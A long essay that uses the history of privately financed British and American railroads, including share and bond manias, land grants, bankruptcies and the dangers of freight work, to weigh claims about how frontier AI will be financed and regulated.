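# Privately Financed Railroads as a Precedent for Frontier AI

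## Railroads as a privately financed technology and the comparison with AI

In the nineteenth century, private companies built and ran almost all of Britain's railways and most of the railroads in the United States for profit. They raised money by selling shares and bonds, and took land under special legal powers. Within a lifetime, railroads grew from a few short lines into the main carrier of freight and passengers over land in both countries. They also killed thousands of people a year. The United States created a federal commission to regulate railroad rates six years before it passed a federal law on railroad safety equipment.

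Writers on artificial intelligence have returned to railroad history because private investors also fund most of AI. The columnist Wooldridge (2025), in *AI's Future May Be Written in Railroads' Past*, sees "extraordinary parallels" between the AI boom and the railway boom, with warnings and lessons in both. The legal scholar Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, starts with the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) of 1887, treating it as the first modern federal regulatory agency, which Congress created to control a technology that had overwhelmed older institutions. Because Wooldridge compares booms and Caputo compares government responses, the railroads could be a good guide for one comparison but not the other.

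### Companies, shares and bonds

A railroad needs an unbroken strip of land, so a single landowner who refused to sell could stop one. Promoters therefore had to apply to a legislature before they could build, for a private Act of Parliament in Britain and usually for a state charter in the United States.

The UK Parliament's *Chester and Crewe Railway Act 1837*, for a line in north-west England, is typical of the Acts that created railway companies. It united the subscribers into "one Body Corporate" with "perpetual Succession and a Common Seal", so the company outlived its members and could sue, be sued and own land in its own name. Such Acts also let companies compel owners to sell their land in return for compensation, a power Americans call eminent domain. The *Lands Clauses Consolidation Act, 1845* supplied standard terms for taking land, which each company's own "special Act" could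 incorporate and supplement with the particulars. The *Railway Companies Act 1867* defined a railway company as one created by an Act of Parliament, or by a certificate under one.

Even a railroad built without public money began with power granted by the government. In exchange, the law treated railroads as common carriers, which meant they had a duty to serve all customers on reasonable terms.

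Railroads also needed capital on a new scale. The line between Worcester and Albany, the largest in the United States in 1850, cost $8 million, according to *The Railroads*, an encyclopedia article on the period's finance. All but the largest textile mills and ironworks cost less than $1 million each. Farmers and businesspeople along the route had paid for most of the early lines, but trunk lines such as the Erie and the Pennsylvania cost tens of millions, far more than local investors could raise. Much of the money came from abroad. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Study of Federal Aid to Rail Transportation* (1977) reports that foreigners held over 85 percent of the Illinois Central's stock in 1876 and, at various times, more than half of the Pennsylvania's.

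Investors could buy a railroad company's shares or its bonds. A shareholder owned part of the company, received a dividend if it made a profit, and was paid last if it failed. British companies commonly sold shares part-paid. The buyer put down a deposit, and the company later made "calls", demands for further instalments of the share's face value, as construction used up the cash. A bondholder lent the company money and was owed fixed interest, and the principal on a set date, whether or not the company made a profit. The company often pledged the line itself as security.

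When a railroad could not pay its bondholders, a court could put it into receivership. A receiver took charge and usually kept the trains running while the creditors and the court reorganised the debts, because a working line was worth far more than its used rail. Investors could lose all their money even though the track remained. The Atlantic and Pacific Railroad went into receivership in 1875. The Northern Pacific went bankrupt the same year but still finished its line to the Pacific in 1883.

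### From the Liverpool and Manchester to the Hepburn Act

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, was the first recognisably modern railway between two cities. It did well with both passengers and freight. Waves of railway promotion, known as railway manias, followed in Britain in the mid-1830s, the mid-1840s and the 1860s.

The United States had 23 miles of railroad line in 1830, and by the U.S. Department of Transportation's figures it had 9,021 in 1850 and 30,626 in 1860. Many of the earliest lines were short links in the canal system, and they connected poorly. In 1860, American companies still used 23 different gauges (distances between the rails), according to *Rail Track Mileage and Number of Class I Rail Carriers* from The Geography of Transport Systems. The first transcontinental line opened in 1869. The network grew to 93,267 miles by 1880, 163,597 by 1890 and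 193,346 by 1900, about three-quarters of its eventual peak.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* dates a uniform gauge across most of the country to 1886. The shared gauge turned hundreds of separate lines into one network, so a freight car could travel behind the engines of many companies. From then on, a car's coupling and brakes had to work with those on other companies' cars and engines.

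The federal Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to oversee railroad rates. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which took full effect in 1900, required automatic couplers and power brakes on trains in interstate commerce. Congress strengthened the rate law with the Elkins amendments of 1903 and then the Hepburn Act of 1906, which let the commission set maximum rates. Regulators had fared poorly between 1887 and 1906, and *Railroads*, an early study of rate-making, titles its chapter on 1887 to 1905 "Emasculation of the Law". Also in 1906, Congress considered block signals, which keep trains a safe distance apart, but asked the commission only to investigate and report on them.

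### How private the money was

The term "privately financed" needs some qualification, more for the United States than for Britain, where Parliament mostly gave companies powers and left them to raise the money themselves.

Between 1850 and 1871, the federal and state governments gave American railroads land equal to about a tenth of the area of the 48 contiguous states. *Land Grants for Railroads and Internal Improvements* puts the total at 176.2 million acres, excluding another 37 million that companies forfeited for not meeting the conditions. The U.S. Department of Transportation puts it at 179 million. The land came in alternate square-mile sections along the route, in a checkerboard pattern. The government kept the other sections and doubled its asking price for them, from $1.25 to $2.50 an acre. Companies could sell their sections to settlers or borrow against them.

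Yet companies built only 18,738 miles with these grants, less than 8 percent of the country's railroad mileage, and fourteen companies received over 90 percent of the land. The 8 percent figure slightly overstates the share built without grants, because the total includes decades of later building. The same lines would still be only about 11 percent of the mileage of 1890.

Six companies building toward the Pacific also received $64.6 million in federal loan bonds. The loans ranged from $16,000 to $48,000 per mile depending on the terrain, according to the encyclopedia entry *Railroads, Federal Land Grants to (Issue)*. The companies repaid nearly all the principal and more than $100 million in interest, leaving about $11 million unpaid.

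The land's value is harder to determine. *Railroads, Federal Land Grants to (Issue)* puts it at about $180 million, based on the dollar an acre the government was then getting for its own land. A federal board that worked from the railroads' net proceeds arrived at $495 million. In return, the land-grant companies carried government freight and passengers at half price and mail at a smaller discount, which had saved the government about $1 billion by 1946. The U.S. Department of Transportation concluded that the government had gained more than it gave, but conceded that timing weakens this conclusion. The railroads received most of their benefit during the grant years and soon after, while most of the government's savings came just before and during the Second World War. At 3 percent interest, a dollar grows to about eight in seventy years, so comparing the land's value with the later savings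 cannot show that the grants paid for themselves.

States, counties and towns put in money too. Majewski, in *Railroads and State Building in the Old South*, finds that before the Civil War state and local governments supplied more than half the capital of southern railroads, against 15 to 20 percent in the North and West. These are shares of capital, while the land-grant figure is a share of mileage, so they can't be added together. Majewski argues that slavery and farming that used a lot of land kept the southern population thin, which made railroads there unprofitable and drove private investors away. Local governments elsewhere gave railroads tax exemptions and land for depots.

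On these numbers, the label "privately financed" fits Britain and most of the American North, but not the South before 1861. It partly fits the far West, where private investors owned the lines but had been unwilling to invest until the government improved the terms.

### The brakeman's work

American railroads mainly carried freight because distances were long and the population was thin, and freight was far more dangerous to workers than passenger traffic, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. The danger was greatest for trainmen, who ran, coupled and braked the trains. Brakemen had two tasks that could kill them, each with a different remedy.

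One was coupling cars. Until late in the century most freight cars had link-and-pin couplers. The link was a long iron loop, and an iron pin dropped from above held one end in a socket on the car. To join a second car, the brakeman stood in the gap while the engine pushed the cars together. He held up the loose end of the link, guided it into the opposite socket and dropped another pin through it. He did this beside the "dead wood", heavy buffers that kept the cars from telescoping into each other. If his attention slipped for a moment, he could lose a finger, a hand or his life, and missing fingers were the mark of an experienced man, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. The work was more dangerous because many cars had couplings that did not match and few had handholds, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *The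 Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993).

The other job was stopping the train. Many freight trains had no power brake, and the rest had one only on the engine. To slow the train, brakemen went along the tops of the moving cars in all weather, turning a handwheel on each car to set its brake. Aldrich's death rates for "braking" cover men who fell from cars and men who struck something overhead. Automatic couplers, which lock when two cars meet, did not protect men on the roofs. Protecting them required the air brake, which uses compressed air to brake the whole train from the locomotive.

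### Frontier AI and the four claims

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text and other data, using many thousands of specialized chips, and sell access to them. Most of the cost is for chips, data centers, electricity and skilled staff. Customers' fees cover some of the cost, and private capital covers most of the rest. This capital comes from shareholders, lenders and the earnings of the hyperscalers, the few very large technology companies that own or rent most of the data centers used for AI.

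That much resembles a railroad company selling shares and bonds to build track before there was traffic for it. But "the railroads are a precedent for AI" is too vague to be right or wrong, because it combines at least four separate claims, any of which could hold for the railroads and fail for AI.

One claim about privately financed railroads is that investors set the pace of building. American construction did not rise smoothly with public need. The annual series *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States*, in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows 7,379 new miles in 1871 and 1,711 in 1875, then 12,876 in 1887 and 1,654 in 1896. Swings that large look like the result of changes in how much money investors would supply. Mileage alone can't prove this, because a depression reduces traffic as well as credit, and land grants also encouraged building in the West.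 The U.S. Department of Transportation blames some of the grants for overexpansion in nearly empty country and for part of the wave of railroad failures in the mid-1870s. Establishing the claim would require showing that construction followed the terms on which companies could raise money.

A second claim is that safety lagged where the losses from accidents fell on someone other than the company. Passenger and freight cars allow a rough comparison. In 1863 Ezra Miller patented a coupling and platform that took out the slack between cars and cushioned sudden stops. Railroads put it on passenger trains, but because it was expensive they kept the link-and-pin coupler on freight trains, where the person at risk was an employee. This is suggestive, but there were other differences between the two. Passengers disliked being jolted and could choose another line, and a freight car that travelled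 over many companies' tracks could not easily use a different coupler from the other cars. Aldrich attributes the lag partly to how little accidents cost employers, since the courts usually let them off, and also to the thin traffic and high wages that made American companies economise on everything. If thin traffic and high wages were the main causes, the lesson for a rich industry such as AI would be much weaker.

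Public demand for federal action on railroad safety was already growing by 1870, well before national accident statistics existed. In 1871 Senator Charles Sumner introduced a resolution for a government investigation. Some states had had railroad commissions since the 1840s, most of them meant to improve safety, though with few powers. The ICC published its first accident statistics in 1889–90, and Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in 1893. Those dates fit the common view that rules came only after someone had counted the harm, but given the earlier demand, it is unclear whether the statistics changed anything or Congress would have acted around then anyway. The question is more pressing for AI, because some of the harms that people fear from it would not occur as a steady yearly toll that an agency could tabulate.

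The fourth claim is that market power drew federal regulation before safety did. Railroad customers in America complained that companies with a local monopoly charged high and discriminatory rates, and Congress responded in 1887, but it did not legislate to protect trainmen until 1893. There are at least two possible explanations for this order. Shippers may have had more votes and money than brakemen, or Congress may have found it easier to justify federal control over prices on interstate traffic than over the equipment on a company's own cars. If the shippers' influence was the reason, we would expect the first federal rules for AI to follow the complaints of its largest and best-organised customers, however large the danger to everyone else.

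## How share and bond markets financed railway booms and busts

British railway companies raised most of their money by selling shares, while American railroads borrowed much more of theirs through bonds. The difference mattered most when investors lost confidence. British shareholders had usually promised money in advance, so building could go on for years after share prices fell. An American railroad had to keep finding new lenders, and work stopped when it couldn't find any more.

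### From prospectus to call

*Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) describes how new British railway companies sold shares in the 1840s. A group of promoters formed a provisional committee and published a prospectus in the newspapers. The prospectus listed the capital sought, the deposit, the committee members, the proposed route and its advantages, and the stockbrokers who would take applications. Applicants usually had to supply a reference, though at the height of the mania this became little more than a formality. The committee then allotted the shares, and each successful applicant paid a 10 percent deposit.

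In return, the subscriber received scrip, a certificate entitling its holder to a number of shares if Parliament approved the company. The promoters had to submit their plans by the end of November for the next parliamentary session. They also had to submit a contract signed by subscribers who had paid their deposits and together promised 75 percent of the capital.

People began trading scrip long before Parliament had decided on the railway's bill. This was illegal, but a certificate belonged to whoever held it, so sellers could pass it on with little fear of a penalty. If Parliament passed the bill, the company could take land, start building and make calls on its shareholders. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who has written several papers on the manias, says in *This time is different* (2010) that calls on a £50 share might be £3 or £5 every few months. The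 company could sue shareholders who did not pay, or take back their shares.

Consider a £50 share with a 10 percent deposit. The buyer pays £5 and still owes £45. Suppose traders come to believe that the share, once fully paid, will be worth £55. The scrip should now sell for about £10, since its new owner will pay another £45 to get something worth £55. The first buyer has made £5 on £5, although the expected value of the finished share has risen by only a tenth. The same arithmetic works in the other direction:

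| Expected value of the fully paid share | Calls still to come | Value of the share with £5 paid | Gain or loss to the first buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| £55 | £45 | £10 | £5 gain |
| £50 | £45 | £5 | none |
| £45 | £45 | nothing | £5 loss |
| £40 | £45 | minus £5 | £10 loss |

In the bottom row, the owner would have to pay someone £5 to take the share, and would still owe the company £45 if no one took it. Odlyzko reports that around 1840 some owners of railway shares did pay buyers to take them, to escape the calls.

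The bet was more attractive before Parliament had voted on a railway's bill. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), a study of the 1840s, compares the deposit to an option, because if Parliament rejected the bill, the subscriber lost the deposit but never had to pay the calls. It could therefore make sense for someone to put down £5 on a share they could never afford to pay for in full, as long as they sold it in time. Until Parliament incorporated the company, however, its original subscribers had unlimited liability for its debts, and Campbell and Turner note that they stayed liable even after selling their scrip. When prices fell, many people turned out to have promised to pay far more money than they had.

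### Three manias, one of them profitable

Britain went through this cycle on a large scale three times. The amounts below are Odlyzko's rough totals for money spent, which often differed greatly from what promoters had announced.

| Mania | Money invested | Main source of new money | Result for ordinary shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830s | about £80 million | calls on ordinary shares | poor for years, then good |
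| 1840s | about £160 million | calls on ordinary shares | very bad |
| 1860s | about £170 million | bonds, preference shares and disguised loans | bad, but losses spread over a larger industry |

Railway share prices jumped in 1835 and 1836 and then collapsed, and for several years the mania looked like a failure. But railway spending peaked in 1838 and 1839, at about 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year, despite financial panics and high interest rates, because shareholders had already promised the money and few wanted to abandon a half-built line.

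In June 1835, for example, shareholders in the London and South Western Railway had paid £10 on each £50 share, and the shares traded at £5.50. The company later issued more shares to cover cost overruns. Someone who began with one share and took up every new issue would have paid in £95.50 by the end of 1843, nearly twice what they had expected, but the holding was then worth £172. The dividend for the second half of 1844 was equivalent to an annual return of almost 10 percent on the money paid in, while government bonds yielded about 3 percent.

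This company did better than most. Odlyzko cites a conservative calculation that the average return on share capital across a large part of the industry was 5.07 percent in 1844. Investors were lucky that promoters had promised dividends as high as 10 to 15 percent, because construction cost about twice the estimates. They were also lucky that errors in the traffic forecasts cancelled out. Promoters had expected most passengers to travel between the cities at either end of a line, but most used the stations in between.

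Investors had seen share prices collapse while companies were making calls and recover once the lines opened, so in the late 1840s many wrongly assumed that prices would recover again as soon as the calls stopped.

The second mania was far bigger. The whole country had only about 2,000 miles of line in 1843. Parliament authorised another 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845 and had fallen by 64 percent by late 1849. Construction spending peaked in 1847, two years after share prices, at about £44 million, compared with an entire national budget of about £50 million. Companies eventually built about half of the mileage Parliament had authorised.

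The new lines cost more to build and earned less than expected. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, finds that promoters had promised to build for about £20,000 a mile and to take in £2,000 a mile each year. Construction cost 50 to 100 percent more than that, while annual revenue was only about £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. Running the trains used about half of the revenue, instead of the expected 40 percent. These figures reduce the return from the promised level of about 6 percent to between 1.25 and 2.5 percent, less than investors could get by lending to the government.

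The East Anglian Railway, which crossed flat, cheap land, was one of the worst cases. Its promoters expected construction to cost £8,786 a mile, but it cost £18,342. As late as 1855 the railway's revenue was £687 a mile, against a forecast of £1,070.

Many people at the time blamed fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who ran several of the largest companies and stole from his shareholders. Odlyzko thinks this explanation excuses everyone else too easily. If corruption had made the lines expensive, costs should have fallen after the crash, when shareholders watched the accounts closely and professional accountants began to audit them, but they did not. Bad accounting mainly hid the problem for a while. For example, a profitable company with 100 miles of line might be building 200 more, in several branches, with 150 of the new miles already open. It could count revenue from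 all 250 open miles but pay dividends on the capital for only 150 of them, because the shares for a branch earned nothing until the whole branch had opened. The dividend therefore looked healthy until the last stretch of track opened.

### Who bought the shares, and why

Britain had enjoyed two good harvests, interest rates were low, and the lines of the 1830s were at last paying well. Changes in the law may also have helped push up prices. *Investor reactions to legislative liberalization and the run-up in British share prices* (Atta-Darkua, Bruner and Miller, 2024) tested this with an event study, which infers the effect investors expect from news by measuring unusual movements in share prices when the news arrives. It covered 18 episodes in 1844 and 1845 when Parliament debated or passed laws that loosened control of business or made companies more open. Returns during these episodes amounted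 to 58.7 percent of the total rise in railway shares up to the peak in August 1845. Large railways in the South and Midlands of England gained most, and several of them were buying up other companies.

One of the laws was the Railway Regulation Act of 1844. William Gladstone, the minister responsible, had first proposed limiting railway profits and letting the government buy companies that earned too much. The companies protested, and the final Act postponed both measures for at least 21 years on new lines. This was good news for shareholders, but some of the gain in share prices may have been relief that the government had postponed a threat it had made only a few months earlier. Investors could also be right that a law would help railways and still pay far too much for the shares.

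Merchants, gentlemen, nobles and officers promised most of the capital in the railway mania, although a more familiar explanation is that ignorant people bought the shares. Victorian satirists wrote about widows, clergymen and penniless clerks gambling on railways, and Odlyzko describes most of the investors as new to the share market. Campbell and Turner checked the lists of subscribers that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. Merchants had promised 30.7 percent of the capital, and gentlemen, nobles and officers another 34.3 percent. Women and clergymen had promised just 1.2 percent, and working-class subscribers about 0.1 percent. About a quarter of all members of Parliament had subscribed. The 3,248 people who subscribed in both phases of the mania supplied nearly half of all the money.

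The lists have serious gaps, though. The 1846 list, which covers the peak, leaves out anyone who had subscribed less than £2,000. A 10 percent deposit on £2,000 was £200, or about eight years' wages for an unskilled worker by Odlyzko's figures, so the list could hardly have included the poor. Both lists also leave out people who later bought scrip from the original subscribers, usually at a higher price. If experienced investors sold to naive ones this way, the lists would not show it.

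Businesspeople started the boom, and the evidence rules out small savers as the source of most of the initial money. On average, the businesspeople chose better projects than inexperienced investors did. Railway insiders did no better than other experienced investors, which counts against the theory that they set out to cheat other investors.

Even investors with business experience failed to see how much revenue the railways would need. Odlyzko calculates that share prices and building plans made sense only if railway revenue rose from £6 million in 1845 to about £60 million by the early 1850s, which would have been more than a tenth of the economy. Revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Anyone could have made this calculation from published figures, but almost nobody did, and the investors included Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill.

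### The 1860s and disguised debt

After this experience, the British public still wanted railways but no longer wanted to buy ordinary railway shares, which paid an average dividend of 1.83 percent in 1850. Bonds and preference shares, which received a fixed payment before ordinary shareholders got anything, paid about 5 percent and almost never defaulted. They were safe because Parliament limited how much a railway could borrow, which left a large amount of ordinary share capital to absorb any losses.

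The third mania, in the 1860s, eroded this layer. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) describes how contractors, lawyers and finance companies got round the limits. In a "contractor's line", the contractor both financed and built the railway, took the company's bonds and shares as payment, and charged perhaps 30 to 40 percent above the normal price. The contractor then used these securities as collateral for a bank loan. If the money ran out with the line half built, the bank had to lend more or lose what it had already lent.

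Another device was the Lloyd's bond, named after the barrister who invented it. An Act of 1844 had banned railways from borrowing beyond the limits Parliament set. A Lloyd's bond was a promise to pay for particular goods or services, so in law it was not a loan. A railway could give one to its contractor for real or pretended work, and the contractor could sell it for cash. Nobody knew how many existed. One estimate at the time was £30 million, which Odlyzko finds implausibly high.

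Overend, Gurney, one of the largest financial houses in London, had moved into this kind of lending. It failed on 10 May 1866, and one of the biggest railway contractors stopped payments the next day. To contain the panic, the government suspended the law that limited how much paper money the Bank of England could issue. A second crash followed in 1867, when investors found that some large, apparently solid railways had been hiding losses.

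Between 1856 and 1866 the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway doubled its capital from £8 million to £16 million, while its annual revenue rose only from £800,000 to £1.2 million. Most of the new capital was in preference shares at 5 percent, so the payments on them used up the extra £400,000 before the company had paid to run more trains. To keep up the dividend on ordinary shares, the directors charged repairs to the construction account. They also hid a bank loan of about £500,000 by taking out other loans for a day or two whenever they drew up the half-yearly accounts.

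The industry as a whole survived this crash better than the one in the 1840s, partly because the new lines expanded an already large network by only about half. Profits on all railway capital, including debt, dipped to 4.01 percent in 1867 and were back at 4.83 percent by 1872.

### American bonds and the builders who paid themselves

American railroads carried much more debt than British railways throughout the nineteenth century. Odlyzko notes that this debt made their securities far more volatile, and that large parts of the American industry went bankrupt several times during the century, while bankruptcy was almost unheard of among British railways before 1866.

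A fall in earnings is more dangerous to a railroad financed with bonds than to one financed with shares, because interest is fixed and dividends are not. A railroad that cost $10 million might earn $800,000 a year after running costs. If shareholders paid for all of it, they can receive 8 percent, or 5 percent if earnings fall to $500,000. If the company borrowed the $10 million at 6 percent, it owes $600,000 in interest every year, and the same fall in earnings puts it in default.

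Bonds suited investors in London or Amsterdam, who knew little about the country a line would cross and wanted a fixed income with the railroad as security. Bondholders paid once and could not be called on for more, so the company had to sell more bonds to pay for each new stretch of line.

People could also get rich by building a railroad that never made a profit. The best-known example is the Union Pacific, which built the eastern part of the first transcontinental line. In 1864 its insiders took over a construction company and renamed it Crédit Mobilier of America, after a French investment bank. The railroad's leading shareholders also owned the construction company, so they were both buyer and seller in the contracts. If a mile of track cost $30,000 to build and the contract price was $50,000, the insiders would keep the $20,000 difference as a building profit, and the railroad would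 carry the full $50,000 on its books. If the railroad had borrowed that $20,000 at 6 percent, it would owe $1,200 a year in interest on each mile for money that never went into the track.

Some of this profit was a reward for risk. By law, the Union Pacific had to sell its shares at full face value, and few outsiders would pay that for a line across almost empty country. The insiders' total profit is still disputed, partly because they took much of their pay in securities of uncertain value. To keep Congress friendly, Oakes Ames, a congressman and leading investor, sold Crédit Mobilier shares to other members for much less than they were worth. A newspaper exposed the sales in 1872, and the House censured Ames and one other member the next year.

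Bond finance could stop suddenly, as it did for the Northern Pacific in 1873. The railroad's banker, Jay Cooke, had become famous for selling Union bonds to ordinary savers during the Civil War, and in 1870 he set out to do the same for a line from the Great Lakes to the Pacific. The company had a huge land grant but no federal loan, and very little traffic. Cooke offered 7.3 percent interest and advertised heavily, but he could not sell enough bonds. His bank kept construction going by lending the railroad deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. In 1873, a financial crisis in Europe further reduced demand for American railroad bonds, and on 18 September Cooke's bank closed. Two days later the New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days.

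The Northern Pacific ran out of lenders and stopped building at the Missouri River, hundreds of miles short of its goal. Work did not properly resume until the end of the decade. The railroad had hardly any traffic to lose in the depression, so this halt is better evidence than the national mileage figures that investors set the pace of building.

The boom of the 1880s ended similarly, but railroads had finished many more lines. The Philadelphia and Reading failed in February 1893, shortly before a general panic, and the Erie, the Northern Pacific (for a second time), the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe followed within the year. By the middle of 1894, receivers were running 192 railroads with about 41,000 miles of line, a little under a quarter of the national network.

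The usual remedy was to replace the old bonds with new ones that carried less interest, and to give the bondholders preferred stock to make up some of the difference. Shareholders often had to pay in cash to keep a stake, so some American investors faced something like the calls made on British shareholders. The bankers who arranged these deals then combined many of the companies into larger systems.

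### Whether the bubbles did any good

Some people argue that bubbles are a useful way to pay for infrastructure, since the tracks survived the investors' losses. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) examines this argument, which Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had recently made about AI. Bezos distinguished "industrial" bubbles from merely financial ones.

Inventors and investors keep only a small part of the value they create, because competitors copy them and prices fall. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies kept 3.7 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that the rest went mostly to consumers. If that is roughly right, sensible investors will build too little, and a mania might correct this by making them too optimistic. A railway could therefore be well worth building even if its shareholders lost heavily.

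Harford put this to three historians of bubbles, William Quinn, John Turner and Odlyzko, and reports that they were less enthusiastic. Quinn objects that the bubble left Britain with a badly designed network, which has caused problems "right up to the present day", while much of Europe planned its railways centrally. Promoters proposed two, three or even four rival lines between the same towns. Nordhaus's figure is an average over many innovations, so it is a poor guide to the third line on a route, which mostly takes passengers from the first two.

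To estimate the waste, the historian Mark Casson designed a network that would have given the same service as Britain's on the eve of the First World War with 25 to 35 percent less track and cost. Casson thought a modest change of policy in 1845 or 1846 could have saved that much. Odlyzko doubts it, because officials and engineers shared investors' mistaken belief that most of the money was in long journeys. A central plan from 1845 might have avoided the duplicate lines but still put many of the others in the wrong places.

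Whether the bubbles did good therefore depends on what would have happened without them. All three manias look worthwhile compared with having no railways. The case for them is much weaker compared with building the same lines more slowly, because demand for railways was real and growing, and Britain built many more miles after each crash. Odlyzko told Harford that the 1830s mania was a success for investors who held on, but that it is debatable whether the public's gains in the 1860s exceeded investors' losses. A more cynical defence, made in a letter to *The Times* in 1866, was that speculators prevented from wasting their money on railways would waste it on something less useful.

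Some of the people who lost money in the railway bubbles had not chosen to take the risk. Quinn writes that a bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it, and gives the 1840s as an example. Yet a severe financial panic struck in the autumn of 1847, and many people blamed it partly on railways for absorbing money and raising interest rates. Lenders closely tied to railway building failed in 1866 and 1873, and the losses reached depositors and businesses that had never bought a railway share.

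## How scarce capital and hurried construction affected safety

Lenders could stop funding an American railroad before it was finished, so its promoters had good reason to get trains running quickly. They laid cheap track and planned to improve the line out of its earnings once traffic grew. This helped the network spread quickly but also made it dangerous. By 1907 railroads had become the largest cause of violent death in the United States, killing almost 12,000 people that year, according to Aldrich's *Death Rode the Rails* (2010).

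### Light track, timber bridges and few signals

Aldrich blames the danger on thin traffic and high wages. With few trains running, each mile of track brought in little revenue to cover the cost of building it, and high wages made it expensive to employ people to work signals or watch the line. As a result, railroads built lines poorly, installed few signals, and had many derailments and collisions.

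An invented example shows why a sensible company might build this way. Suppose solid track costs $20,000 a mile more than light track and saves $1,000 a year in repairs, delays and wrecks. At 4 percent interest, the extra money costs $800 a year, so the solid track is worth building. At 8 percent it costs $1,600, so the light track is cheaper. If traffic later doubles and the savings rise to $2,000, rebuilding is worthwhile even at 8 percent. But the company counts only its own losses, and railroads usually paid little when a worker died.

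The earliest lines saved iron by fastening thin iron straps to wooden rails. Sometimes a strap came loose and burst through the floor of a passing carriage. Newspapers called these straps "snakeheads", and Engineering Ethics Blog's *Death Rode the Rails, Indeed* (2020) notes that they frightened many more passengers than they killed. Companies also used cheap cast-iron wheels and ran trains in both directions on a single track. The historian Williams-Searle, who reviewed Aldrich's book, writes that the light construction astounded European observers.

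Track that was adequate when it opened could become dangerous within a few years. *In the Unlikely Event* (Kuenker, 2016), a history of American transport disasters, summarises Aldrich's point that trains soon became too heavy and fast for the weak rails. Bridges had the same problem, and the Federal Railroad Administration lists a collapse at Mishawaka, Indiana, that killed 41 people in 1859. Flimsy wooden cars made accidents worse because they could telescope into one another and catch fire from their stoves and lamps.

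Head-on collisions, such as the one that killed 66 people at Camp Hill, Pennsylvania, in 1856, had a different cause. On a single track, trains had to pass each other at sidings, and at first crews had only the timetable to go by. If a train was late, the crew waiting for it could not know whether it was a mile away or had broken down far up the line. The telegraph let a dispatcher change the meeting place, but *The Economics of Railroad Safety* (Savage 1998) notes that not every company paid for a telegraph, and head-on collisions persisted into the 1880s.

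Accident records may understate how much construction mattered. The Federal Railroad Administration reprints a list of 569 worker deaths in 1890 that attributes 337 to negligence in running the trains and only 61 to defects in the road. The list is far from complete, since the agency's figures imply that about 1,560 trainmen alone died in 1893. The agency also doubts the negligence category, because investigations were not uniform. Even an accurate count could understate the role of construction. If a tired crew misread an order and met another train head-on, the cause would be recorded as negligence, even though the same mistake would probably have hurt no one on a double track.

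### American and British death rates

Aldrich compares the number of workers who died each year for every thousand employed:

| Workers | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All British railway workers | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| All American railroad workers | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| British trainmen | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| American trainmen | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

American trainmen died on the job at twice the British rate in 1889 and more than three times the British rate in 1901. Over those twelve years, the British rate fell by almost half, while the American rate fell by only about a seventh. The Federal Railroad Administration reports one death for every 115 American trainmen in 1893. At that rate, a man who did the job for ten years had about a one in twelve chance of dying at work.

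Bad track and missing signals account for only part of the gap. American railroads carried mostly freight, and coupling and braking freight cars was dangerous whatever the condition of the line. A railway with heavy passenger traffic also employs more station staff, who face less danger and so lower the average risk for all workers.

Aldrich's figures allow a rough correction for the special dangers of freight work. In 1895, coupling accidents, falls from cars and overhead obstructions killed 3.64 of every thousand American trainmen, and all other causes killed 2.81. Subtracting only coupling deaths from the British rate leaves 2.39. The same calculation for 1901 leaves 4.54 American deaths per thousand and 1.47 British ones. The dangers of freight work therefore explain most of the difference between the two countries in 1895 but less than half of it in 1901. The remaining deaths include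 men run over by trains in yards as well as those killed in wrecks, so they do not measure the effects of bad construction alone.

The widening gap is hard to explain if thin traffic was the main cause. American traffic was growing fast, and Savage reports that trains ran 70 percent more miles in 1910 than in 1890. If companies improved their lines as earnings grew, American death rates should have moved closer to British ones. The extra trains may have made single-track lines more dangerous immediately, while second tracks and signals came years later. British companies may also have improved faster for reasons unrelated to traffic, such as government inspection of accidents.

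Passenger deaths per mile fell on American railroads between 1890 and 1910, but reported passenger injuries per mile nearly doubled. By Savage's figures, 24 passengers died for every billion passenger-miles in 1890, 16 in 1900 and 10 in 1910. Someone who travelled 1,000 miles by train in 1890 had about a 1 in 41,000 chance of dying, hundreds of times lower than a trainman's risk in a year. Savage cites research that found far more casualties in the United States than on comparable European railroads, though an exact comparison with Britain is impossible because British companies counted journeys rather than miles.

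Savage also reports that railroads were much safer than the stagecoaches they replaced and considerably safer than steamboats, which often exploded. Cheap lines that opened early may therefore have saved some lives by moving travellers off the roads and rivers. This defence does not cover the danger to brakemen, whose jobs the railroads had created.

### Scarcity, haste and distress

Savage traces the early safety problem to "the hasty construction of new lines by undercapitalized firms" that wanted land grants. This explanation combines a shortage of money with a reason to hurry, but a company could have either without the other. An established company, for example, could run into financial trouble long after it had finished building.

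A company short of capital might still build carefully within its budget by going around hills instead of through them, using timber in place of stone, and running its trains slowly. If scarcity was the main problem, safety should have improved as companies grew richer. Aldrich's book partly supports this, since according to Williams-Searle it concludes that financially successful companies were the real innovators in safety. But Williams-Searle also criticises Aldrich for relying heavily on company records and very little on the journals of the railroad unions. The managers who wrote the company records had good reason to present dangerous cost-cutting as necessary.

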